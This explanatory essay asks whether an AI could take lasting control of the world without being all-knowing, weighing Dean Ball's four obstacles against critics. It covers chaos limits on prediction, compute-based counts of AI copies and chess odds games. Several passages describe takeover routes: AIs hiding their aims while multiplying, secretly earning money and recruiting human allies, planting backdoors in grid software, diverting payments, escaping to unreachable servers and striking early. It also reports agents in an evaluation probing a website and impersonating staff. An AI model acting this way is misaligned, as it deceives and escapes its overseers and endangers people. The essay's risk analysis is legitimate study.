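# Could an AI take lasting control without being all-knowing or all-powerful? Limited advantages, persuasion and the obstacles

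## What does it mean to say that an AI need not be all-knowing or all-powerful?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain so much power that humans can no longer overrule them. People who work on AI disagree sharply about whether this could happen. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of OpenAI, put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026). Earlier that year Dean Ball had called the danger highly unlikely, for reasons that have little to do with how well companies train or guard their systems.

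The policy analyst Ball argues in *2023*, an essay named after the year in which these views took shape, that intelligence "is neither omniscience nor omnipotence". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced Ball as the main staff writer of the US government's AI Action Plan. Ball expects machines to become more intelligent than people, probably within a decade, but doubts how much that intelligence can achieve. On this view, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers or users intend, would fail to take over the world even if nobody had built any safeguards against it.

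Ball gives four reasons. A takeover costs money, so the AI would first have to acquire capital. It would have to act on economies and other complex systems whose behaviour even a superintelligence could not reliably predict. It would need knowledge that people keep hidden and that it could not work out from first principles. It would also repeatedly face procedures in which humans check what is going on. Ball does not claim that any one of these obstacles would be enough, but is confident because of their combination.

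The talk of omniscience is aimed at Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to Ball, Yudkowsky has claimed that a sufficiently superintelligent system could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. Yudkowsky has also described an AI that designs a nucleic acid sequence, builds molecular machinery from it and uses that machinery to take over the world. Ball concedes that if an AI could get from today's science to full molecular engineering almost overnight, a ban on AI development would be right.

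Critics answered that the argument only requires an AI to be better than the people and institutions that oppose it. One reader commented on Ball's essay that a superhuman manipulator could take power as human dictators do, only far more effectively, without being all-knowing or all-powerful. Another pointed to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over through ordinary politics, an industrial build-up and biological weapons. A longer reply, *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026), by a Substack writer named Alon, takes the four obstacles one at a time. On prediction, Alon grants that no intelligence could foresee everything a chaotic system will do, but argues that to be a concern, an AI would only have to handle such systems better than humans, who reshape the world without predicting it perfectly either.

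This modest picture of superintelligence predates Ball's essay. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the risk seriously but holds that an AI might outclass humans on almost any problem and still fall far short of omniscience. Nielsen adds that people who credit future AI with godlike powers invite reasonable scepticism.

### What the two slogans leave open

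Both slogans are true, and together they settle nothing. Write C for what an AI can do, T for what a takeover requires and O for omnipotence. Ball's slogan amounts to C < O. The critics' slogan amounts to T < O. Neither inequality tells anyone whether C is larger than T, and that is the whole question. To move from "not omnipotent" to "too weak" is to skip a step, and so is to move from "omnipotence is not required" to "strong enough". (Real abilities do not line up on a single scale, and T shifts with the defences people put up and with how much they have already handed over to machines. The gap in the reasoning is the same.)

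The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a version of the first mistake when discussing Ball's essay in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*. People list things a superintelligence could not do, or bottlenecks it would meet, and conclude that it would not differ much from present AI. Mowshowitz says that Ball does not make this error, which seems fair, because the four obstacles are an attempt to show that T is high and deserve an answer on those terms. On the critics' side, Alon takes a different shortcut by writing that a superintelligence would "by definition" navigate complex systems better than humanity could. If that ability is part of the definition, someone still has to show that anything fitting the definition can exist.

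The commenter who brought up AI 2027 argued that to deny a takeover is possible is in effect to bet that AI will stall before it can do every economically relevant task. Human minds run an economy that builds the most complicated chip-making machines in the world, so an AI workforce that could do all those tasks would match what humanity can do without any superhuman foresight. The commenter agreed that takeover looks unlikely if AI does stall before that point, because the systems could not sustain themselves afterwards. Ball does say, in a passage about jobs, that AI probably will not "automate the economy" or displace most human labour. So the two sides may disagree less about the nature of intelligence than about how much of the world's work machines will end up doing.

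Sceptics often ask for a concrete plan of takeover, but Nielsen points out that any path a human can describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence. Some vagueness is therefore unavoidable, whether or not the danger is real. This vagueness is not evidence for either side, though it leaves people who assert the danger with less to show in support of their claim.

### Superintelligence, decisive advantage, lasting control

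From here on, "superintelligence" means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. This is close to how the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that set most of the vocabulary. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, uses a more demanding definition, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". An AI that surpasses humanity militarily is already close to a takeover. The narrower definition is better here because it leaves open the step from thinking well to holding power, which Ball disputes.

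Bostrom also supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage". It means a lead, in technology or anything else that matters, large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world, as a participant explained in *Superintelligence 7*, part of Grace's (2014) online reading group on the book. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the situation. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be sufficient today.

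Even with hindsight, it can be hard to say who had an advantage large enough to dominate the world. A member of Grace's group suggested that the United States had one in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large part of its territory, much of its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that, whatever the country as a whole might have done, a small group inside it would have found world domination hard.

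Lasting control means power that its holder can keep indefinitely, through deaths, revolts and the rise of rivals. An AI might meet the definition of takeover for a month without ever coming near lasting control. Bostrom calls a holder of lasting control a "singleton", which another member of the group explained as an entity that has attained ultimate power in society and keeps it, however much or little it uses that power.

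### Killing humanity, ruling it, escaping it

Writers on both sides often conflate three outcomes that require different abilities. To kill everyone, an AI would need a sufficiently destructive means and, if it was to outlast its victims, a way to keep its hardware and power supply running without them. It would not need anyone to obey it. To rule people, it would need their continued obedience, even though some would resist and some would look for weapons that work against it. The EA Forum entry therefore suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction, since it may require safety from every existing or future attack.

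Escape requires much less than takeover. An AI that got a copy of itself running on computers its makers could not reach, and found a way to pay for them, would have escaped human control without controlling any humans. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, notes that an AI that turns on its creators may have no plan to take over the world. It might only be trying to gain room to act on its own, or to block a takeover by a stronger AI. Escape could still be the first step towards a takeover.

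These distinctions show how limited Ball's denial is. Ball doubts that an AI could "eradicate or enslave humanity", which covers killing and ruling but not escape, and allows in the same essay that malicious use of AI might prove catastrophic. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead that may be too small for takeover but is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI with such a lead could launch a plan too early, kill hundreds of millions of people and still fail to take control, so this could happen even if Ball is right about takeover.

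### What humans would lose

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, *The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2024) defines takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. This definition excludes cases in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power for themselves, or in which the world becomes too complicated for people to steer.

Bales starts by distinguishing power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over need not harm anyone. A good basketball coach, for example, has it over a team that has consented to it. When power-over is illegitimate, Bales calls it *domination*. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the power-to that matters most, the capacity to feed and house themselves, form ties and build a decent life. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity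 as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human tyrant does not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human is still deciding.

The three do not always occur together. Bales imagines AI systems that leave humanity most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. In that scenario, people might live well and take orders from nobody, yet have no say in almost everything that happens.

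Bales uses this distinction to show that one argument for human disempowerment relies on two different senses of "power". The argument is that AI will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. The usual case for the first premise is about power-to, because money, energy and technology help with nearly any goal. But one party can gain power-to without taking it from another. A researcher who cures cancer gains a good deal of it, and so do the patients. The second premise is true only of power-over.

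Two better arguments remain. The first is that an AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. The second is that it might leave people without what they need by gathering resources for itself, even if it never gives anyone an order. Both arguments are strongest if the AI has what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which span long periods and large scales and which more resources would always help it pursue.

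The first argument applies only to an AI whose abilities fall in a middle range. An AI that was too weak could not dominate people, while a strong enough one would have little use for their work and little to fear from their anger, and so little reason to dominate them. Bales thinks it is an open question whether this "Goldilocks zone" exists. If it does, an AI's limits are part of what would make it dangerous to people's freedom. The argument from resources does not depend on the zone.

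Bales ends with ten claims, most of them empirical, that bear on whether radical disempowerment would follow. Four are about what goals AI systems will have. Three are that some systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, that AI systems will outnumber humans, and that humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power. The other three are about circumstances, such as whether force would serve an AI better than trade. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest claims speculative and the matter unsettled, but leans towards scepticism.

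### The argument in steps

Dung sets out such a case in premises in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argues that it is possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that competition will lead someone to build it, that giving it the right goals looks like a hard technical problem, and that it will then try to disempower humanity. The final step is that an AI that is capable of this and tries will succeed. That step is safe because "capable" already assumes so much, but Ball denies that an AI would be capable in this sense. The claim that an AI is capable breaks down into roughly the following premises, each listed beside the question that tests it.

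1. Taking and keeping control does not require knowledge or foresight that no mind could have. *(Would limits on what any mind can know or predict prevent a takeover?)*
2. It requires an advantage over human opponents in the abilities that decide such contests, and an AI could have an advantage of the necessary size. *(How large an advantage would an AI need? What do human dictators and conquerors show?)*
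3. At least one route leads from those abilities to power over people and resources. Persuasion is the route that critics of Ball mention most readily. *(How could persuading people lead to power? How persuasive are AI systems in experiments, and do they sway people outside them? How far beyond human ability could persuasion go?)*
4. Opponents would not stop the AI on the way. *(Would governments, rivals and other AI systems stop it?)*
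5. Its material needs would not stop it either. *(Would dependence on people and machines stop it?)*
6. Once in control, it could stay there. *(Could an AI keep power longer than a dictator can?)*

An AI that tried to take lasting control could therefore succeed without being all-knowing or all-powerful. Whether an AI would try is a separate question, which Dung addresses in its own premise.

Since the conclusion follows from the six premises, it is at least as probable as all six being true together. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80% and treats them as independent gets 0.8⁶, or about 26%, for all six; at 90% each, the figure is 53%. This arithmetic is why Ball insists on the combination of obstacles. It also shows a weakness in Alon's reply, because Alon argues that an AI could get past each of the four obstacles but says little about getting past all of them in one attempt.

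Assuming that the obstacles are independent favours the sceptic, though. People own the capital, keep the secrets and staff the oversight, so an AI that was good enough at influencing people would make progress against three of Ball's four obstacles with that one ability, while an AI that wasn't would struggle with all three.

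## Would limits on what any mind can know or predict prevent a takeover?

Two of Ball's four obstacles, unpredictable systems and hidden knowledge, would hinder any mind, however intelligent. They come from three separate limits. Measurements are never perfect, and in chaotic systems small errors soon ruin a forecast. Some processes have no shortcut, so learning the outcome requires going through every step. And some knowledge can't be reached by thought alone, because it is in other people's heads or nobody has done the experiment yet.

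### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that nothing in our universe could do this. They consider a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow, so any limit on what it can predict also applies to weaker minds.

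A system is chaotic if small errors in what an observer knows about it grow exponentially. An initial error δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the forecast horizon, which Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, set out before explaining where it fails:

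T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here T is how far ahead the forecast stays useful, λ is the rate at which errors grow (the Lyapunov exponent) and ln is the natural logarithm. Better instruments make δ smaller, but δ is inside the logarithm, so T increases only modestly. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements ten times as precise then extend the forecast by about 6.6 days. A million is six factors of ten, so measurements a million times as precise extend it by only about 40 days.

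Some systems can be predicted only a very short way ahead. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three discs, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. Every bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by at least five. An error the width of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit on a disc into a miss. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than an atom's width without making its speed less certain, so no amount of intelligence would extend the forecast much further.

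Weather is harder to predict than the formula suggests, because λ is not constant and small errors grow faster than large ones. Valadão and colleagues give a classical argument for why this limits prediction. An error in small eddies spreads to eddies twice the size in about the time the small ones take to turn over, and smaller eddies turn over faster. Each halving in size multiplies the time by about 0.63. Even an error that begins in infinitely small eddies would therefore reach the largest ones after 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …, or about 2.7, of the largest eddies' turnover times. Making the first error smaller only adds terms at the far end of this series, which are too small to extend the forecast much. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes the same fixed horizon.

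Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this horizon in a conventional, physics-based weather model by shrinking the errors in the starting data to as little as a thousandth of their present size. Forecasts lengthened as the simple formula predicts until the errors were about a tenth of their present size. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days on the measure they chose. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* reports that useful forecasts now reach about ten days, and that starting data ten times better would add at most five more days.

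One recent result suggests that weather may be predictable further ahead. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of the AI weather model GraphCast until its forecasts matched the actual weather of 2020. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the adjustment relied on knowing the weather in advance, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in real time. The same starting conditions cut errors at ten days by 86% in GraphCast but by no more than 21% in a second model, so part of the adjustment must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Selz and Craig found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced the growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way, and they trust conventional models more on this question. On either view,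 the limit for predicting weather is a matter of weeks.

Much about a chaotic system is still predictable. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer on average than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict such averages better than people do and might find patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also shift unpredictably.

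### Processes without a shortcut

Knowing the starting state exactly would solve the problem of chaos for a forecaster, but not the problem of computational irreducibility, an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to work through every step. By contrast, astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without following the Moon through every orbit in between.

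Ball asks the reader to imagine a dry, mountainous planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligent AI gets a map of the planet and must predict exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball says no computation could reach the answer faster than nature does, so the AI would have to wait the 50 years.

This goes further than irreducibility does, because irreducibility concerns the number of steps, not how quickly a machine can take them. A weather model also works step by step, but it finishes a ten-day forecast long before the ten days are over because it leaves out most of the detail. Ball's question rules this out, since an answer must give exact positions and not just where the water will generally end up. But a settler deciding where to build a town could manage with the general answer, since water collects on low ground. Irreducibility would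 only defeat a takeover plan that needed an exact prediction.

### Knowledge that thinking cannot supply

Ball uses the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as an example of a company whose knowledge an AI could not simply read. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what the company knows. Other parts are tacit, meaning that nobody could write them down, and no single employee knows all of it. Ball presents this as a case of the knowledge problem described by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among so many people that no central planner could gather it.

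In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, Alon replies that people often steal secrets. By Alon's count, at least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and in 2025 TSMC caught nine of its engineers taking more than 1,000 photographs of its newest manufacturing process. This is a good answer about secrets but a weaker one about tacit skill, because a thief who has photographs of a process still has to learn to carry it out. Even with its spies, the Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until 1949.

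Still, an AI might not need the skill. Hayek was defending markets, which let people benefit from knowledge they do not have. Phone companies buy TSMC's chips without knowing how to make them, and an AI with money could do the same. Dispersed knowledge is a much greater obstacle to an AI trying to do without the people who have it.

Some knowledge can only be gained by experiment. Ball imagines Aristotle raising a baby with an IQ of 1,000 in ancient Greece, and doubts that the child would invent all of modern science. Alon agrees, but points out that an AI would start with much of what humanity has already written down. Ten thousand copies thinking at ten times human speed would also do about 274 years of human thinking in a day.

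Thinking faster does not make cells grow faster or metal fatigue sooner, however. Suppose a project takes ten years, with six spent thinking and four waiting for results. Infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to four years. To do better, the AI would have to choose its experiments more cleverly or run more of them at once. Ball has argued for automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. These would speed up science, but they would also loosen this limit for any AI that gained control of them.

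In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader observed that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing, manufacture and approval may take a year or more. The reader asked whether anyone would bet the planet that no intelligence could get from there to designing a self-replicating virus. Another reader would not take that bet, but doubted that computation could produce a virus able to kill everyone without many laboratory experiments. Both points seem right, because an attacker could skip the approval and much of the safety testing but would still have to find out whether the virus worked.

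### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger concludes from the pinball example that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Expert players are a difficult case for this claim, because the 12-bounce limit on prediction is real but is a poor guide to how well they can play. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on the flippers, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. In the discussion of the pinball essay, one reader quoted the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days.

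Suppose again that errors double every two days, but that someone checks the system every day and nudges it back towards its course. Between checks, the error grows by a factor of about 1.4. If each nudge removes more than about 30% of the error, the error never builds up, and one day's foresight is enough to keep the system on course for years. The prediction horizon needs to be longer than the gap between corrections, but it doesn't need to be as long as the plan.

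Speed can therefore make up for poor foresight. A comment on the pinball essay gives the example of hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if nothing held it. The systems that control it are very fast but not very intelligent. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes a similar point about weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds if they make adjustments every day.

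In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader noted that people cope with weather mostly by finding ways to handle whatever comes, and only partly by forecasting it. Another argued that an AI asked to solve a problem would make plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". A third went further, arguing that because tiny causes have large effects in chaotic systems, someone who knew such a system well enough could steer it with very weak pushes.

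This last claim met the most serious resistance. A system may contain other controllers, one reader replied, and if they react faster they can cancel an outsider's push with far less intelligence than it took to design. They can also make themselves hard to predict by basing decisions on random numbers. Steering a chaotic system works only for as long as the steering continues, and a system that loses contact with its controller will stop doing what the controller wanted. People are controllers of this kind. (How well anyone could predict a human mind is a further question. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important behaviour unpredictable.)

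Planners can also choose plans that depend little on what they can't predict. In 1944 the Allies picked a few possible days for the Normandy landings weeks ahead, without knowing what the weather would be. They then postponed by a day because of a bad forecast and went ahead when the forecast improved slightly. Knowing that a system is chaotic helps with this kind of planning because it rules out many approaches before anyone wastes effort on them, as *Applications of Chaos* (2024) describes from an engineer's point of view.

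Every human conqueror faced the same limits. None could forecast the weather a month ahead, predict an economy or learn all of an enemy's secrets, yet some conquered large empires. Their record shows that this kind of ignorance, which defenders share, does not protect a country from conquest. It does not prove that a takeover is possible, because none of them conquered the whole world.

These limits may still make an advantage in intelligence less useful. AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters more for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term ones, where everyone depends on rules of thumb. Their evidence is Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete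 with a superintelligence. AI Impacts accepts that each increase in intelligence may help less in a chaotic setting, but doubts the conclusion because good rules of thumb are hard to find and chief executives may owe their jobs to charisma or some other skill that the tests did not measure. The argument suggests that the gap between an AI and its opponents would be smaller, but not that it would disappear.

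### Which plans the limits do rule out

Limits on prediction most clearly rule out long, intricate plans that run in secret. AI Impacts describes a kind of story in which an AI shut in a box says something that changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events too complicated for people to follow and ends with nanofactories killing everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because somewhere the chain would pass through something chaotic. The AI could keep it on course only by intervening repeatedly, and each intervention would give someone another chance to notice. But an AI that gathered money, access and allies while it waited for an opening would not need to know in advance what that opening would be.

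Plans that depend on untested technology also look much less likely to work. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI goes from a nucleic acid sequence to molecular machinery through a long series of inventions, all of which must work with little or no trial and error. A takeover through money, politics and existing weapons requires far fewer new inventions. The AI might also get people to do many of the experiments, since most of the research would have ordinary uses and companies would be glad to pay for it.

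The need to learn by trial also makes a first attempt less likely to succeed. Yudkowsky says that humanity has to get alignment right on the first try. Alon explains that a capable enough AI might prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. The AI has a similar problem, because it cannot rehearse a takeover of the real world and people may shut it down if it fails. A single attempt with a 10% chance of success will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of seven independent attempts succeeds at those odds is about 52%. The number of attempts an AI would get depends largely on whether people notice the first failure and how they respond.

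## How large an advantage would an AI need?

An AI that had several attempts at a takeover could still fail every time if its opponents were strong enough. How large an advantage it would need depends partly on where the advantage comes from. The AI might think better than people, exist in millions of copies, or start with control of money and machines its owners gave it.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without superior thinking, because there might be so many of them. Karnofsky supposes that each system can do what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, and not much more, and that for some reason they all cooperate to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet.

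In this account, the AIs mostly behave well while companies multiply them for profit, much as would-be revolutionaries wait until enough others are ready to join. Meanwhile, they earn money and recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property in their own names. The authorities would struggle to tell the resulting base from an ordinary business. By the time its purpose was clear, governments might hesitate to attack it.

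### Counting the copies

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever can afford to train one can also afford to run a great many copies. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky's estimate comes down to one division:

N = C / (r × s)

Here N is the number of copies, C is the computation used in training, r is the computation one copy needs per second and s is the number of seconds the copies run. For a system trained around 2036, Karnofsky assumes that C is 10³⁰ and r is 10¹⁴. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation used in one training run could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. If the copies did paid work, they could rent more computers and run more copies.

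Nobody has come close to a training run of that size. The largest that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, has recorded is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using that figure in the same division gives only about 159,000 copies. But AI companies have far more computing power than this figure implies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Worldwide, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s were in operation, according to the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

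Chips do only a fraction of the computation they are rated for. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* accounts for this and estimates that 480,000 H100s perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day when running models. The last two rows of this table scale up that figure. The middle column uses Karnofsky's value of r, and the right-hand column uses 10¹⁵, a common estimate for the human brain.

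| Computation available | Copies if r = 10¹⁴ | Copies if r = 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's training run, spread over a year | 317 million | 32 million |
| Grok 4's training run, spread over a year | 159,000 | 16,000 |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 4.2 million | 420,000 |
| All AI chips in operation, end of 2025 | 39 million | 3.9 million |

On Karnofsky's own value of r, then, all the AI chips in the world could have run copies equal to less than 1% of the working-age population. That figure is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's share of it grew even faster. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace one would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy, because companies already spend close to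 $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres.

The most uncertain assumption is r. To avoid basing it on the brain, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day and converted that into human working days. A person thinking for a working day gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output equals that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 uses many more tokens than that to do a day's worth of software tasks, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the computing power of the same chips by the brain-based value of 10¹⁵ gives only about 100,000. The two methods therefore differ by a factor of about 70, equal to nearly four years of growth in the world's chips at the 2025 rate.

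In all these counts, one copy replaces one person, which is not yet true. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Copies would also be scarce at first if the first AI to match top experts did so only by thinking at great length about every problem, because r would be high.

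A company can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If a committee supervising such an AI met weekly, the AI would have the equivalent of almost a year to think between meetings.

Numbers and speed would be much less of an advantage if the copies worked against one another, and Karnofsky mostly assumes, rather than argues, that they would cooperate. Systems from the same training process might well have similar goals, but they would still have to organise in secret, which is hard even for people who want the same thing. Coups often fail because the plotters can't be sure who will support them.

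### Chess with missing pieces

Suppose instead that the AI is alone and poorly equipped, and its only advantage is better thinking. Many people would expect the side with more resources to win. We can test this intuition in chess, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting the game without one of their pieces.

The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero has versions that specialise in playing at odds, such as starting without a knight. One of them played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. It won 14 and lost two, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, lost to it 14 to 2 at knight odds in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. He expected a missing rook to make more of a difference, but lost that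 match too, 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew a match at an even faster speed when the engine played without its queen.

In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first titled player to outscore the engine over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Most players would resign in such a position. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14.

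People did much better when they had time to think. At rook odds in blitz, the engine won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine against players from the world's top 50. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares this with a match in which the humans had 90 minutes a side and the engine still moved at blitz speed. The engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, but its opponents were rated almost 550 points lower on average. After adjusting for the opponents' ratings, the engine performed about 600 rating points worse in the slower games. Under the standard formula, a player rated 600 points higher than an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−600/400)), or about 97%. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, an international master would break even with the engine in slow games at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster would break even at knight odds.

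Skill can make up for having fewer resources, but only up to a point. A chess engine that starts without a rook probably cannot beat a grandmaster who has time to think. Nobody can use chess results to calculate how large an advantage an AI would need in politics or war, where defenders can bring in reinforcements, change the rules or switch off the computer. The engine's specialised network had also trained for games at odds, while an AI could not practise taking over the world. The human players also had no engines to help them. A grandmaster with an extra rook and an engine to consult would almost certainly win, which is one reason AI systems on the human side could matter a great deal.

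Kaufman mentions two details that should encourage defenders. When the engine was far behind, it would generally allow a draw by repetition. A draw did not help anyone win the prize, but it would be enough for people who only wanted to stay in control. Xiong had a losing record on the first day but improved with practice, so a defender who survives the first encounters may learn to win later ones.

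Games also differ in how much room they leave for skill. Grace, who runs AI Impacts, calls this "headroom" in a list of counterarguments the organisation published in 2022. Noughts and crosses has none, since no machine can beat a careful adult at it. Grace guesses that many important tasks have plenty, especially those where the aim is to do better than an opponent, but regards this as an open question.

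### What people hand over

The engine in the chess matches starts with less than its opponent, but an AI in the real world might start with a lot, because people give AI systems access to things so that the systems can do work for them. Each grant of access lowers T, what a takeover still requires, even if C, the AI's ability, stays the same.

An AI without a bank account has to persuade or deceive someone into opening one, while an AI that already pays a company's suppliers only has to send some of the money elsewhere. An AI that writes the control software for a power grid can leave itself a way in instead of hacking the grid from outside. Weapons are the extreme case. Sotala notes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with merely human intelligence, and the same would be true of an AI.

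Owners might hand over control because competitors are doing so or because they trust the system. Sotala also describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. If its advice had never been wrong, employees might not want to risk their jobs by going against it, and the AI would be in charge in practice.

In late 2026, people were rapidly handing over more work to AI. The capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently doubled about every month. Agents do not always stay within their task. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, during another organisation's alignment evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff,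 though they reached no private data.

Access is weaker than ownership, because people can cancel a password or give a job back to a human. Its value to an AI depends on how much the AI could do before anyone withdrew it. An AI that manages one company's payments could steal some money and then lose the job. If thousands of companies relied on copies of the same AI and had dismissed the people who used to do the work, withdrawing access would be slow and expensive.

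Karnofsky warns that limiting the number of AI systems would not necessarily be safe. With plenty of computing power to rent and few other AIs competing for it, a single escaped AI could copy itself quickly. This seems right, but the AI would start without the accounts and authority that wide deployment provides, and would have to acquire them without being noticed.

### Enough for a catastrophe

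A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for world domination. Sotala's lower standard, a major strategic advantage, requires only the power to cause a catastrophe. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would have met only the lower standard. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and cause at least ten million deaths.

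Taking lasting control would require a much narrower ability than superintelligence. Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous if it had one of the "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and was mediocre at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the defences it faced. A pathogen that would devastate a world without vaccines might do little harm in one that could produce them within weeks.

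An AI with a major strategic advantage might also have a reason to act before it was ready. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance in two years if no rival AI moved first and shut it out, but there is a 90% chance that one will. Waiting would then give it only a 4% chance, so an AI that cared only about taking over would try now and probably fail. Sotala calls one such scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which several systems attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

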